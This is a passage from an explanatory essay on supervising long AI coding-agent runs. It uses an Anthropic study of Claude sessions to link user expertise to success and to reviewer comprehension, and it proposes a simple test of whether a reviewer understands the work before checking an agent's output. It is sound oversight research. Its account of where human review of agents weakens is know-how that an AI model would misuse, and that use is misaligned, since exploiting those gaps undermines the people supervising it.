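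Knowledge of the business also affects how well people direct agents. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task, which is different from programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow and notice the case it gets wrong.

| Outcome of the session | Novices | More experienced users |
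| :-- | --: | --: |
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Success with firm evidence after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Failed and abandoned without any code after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone except novices) |

These figures compare sessions matched by work, value, month and subject. Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, so a reviewer seems to need working knowledge of the field rather than mastery. Occupation mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, there was firm evidence of success in 34% of those run by people in software jobs and 29% of those run by others. This supports having a bookkeeper review the export, even if they can't program.

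However, the ratings are partly circular because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and it judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went smoothly for other reasons could have made its user look more expert. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone went on to use the code, and the study left out unattended runs, where a lack of expertise might matter most.

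Long runs could also erode the understanding that a good review requires. A developer who writes an export learns how the system stores invoices, which cases are awkward and what the request left out, while one who delegates it learns only what they read afterwards. Claude tended to work longest between prompts when people had decided the least about the plan. It took about 16 actions per prompt in sessions where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, compared with eight where the user made more than 80% of the decisions on how to carry out the work.

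The user also has a lot to read. Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per prompt, which takes ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute, plus time to think about the code. It averaged 3,200 words for experts and 600 for novices. Experts may be able to supervise longer runs because they know which parts to check, or they may give more precise instructions. Anthropic measured how the sessions ended but didn't test what users understood.

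In oversight experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who hadn't done the work accepted almost half of the wrong answers, which gives some reason for concern. But those participants judged short research tasks, and the experiments didn't compare short runs with long ones. To measure the effect on developers, researchers would have to randomly assign similar tasks to short and long runs, then ask the developers to explain the code and find planted errors in it.

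If understanding declines with the length of a run, the checkpoint formula gives intervals that are too long, because it treats a reviewer as equally good at spotting errors after one hour and after ten. A team can easily test for this decline in its own work. Before opening the agent's file, the bookkeeper takes one invoice with several items and writes down the rows it should produce. If the bookkeeper can't do this, more time with the agent's code won't help, and the team needs to settle what the export is for before the agent continues.
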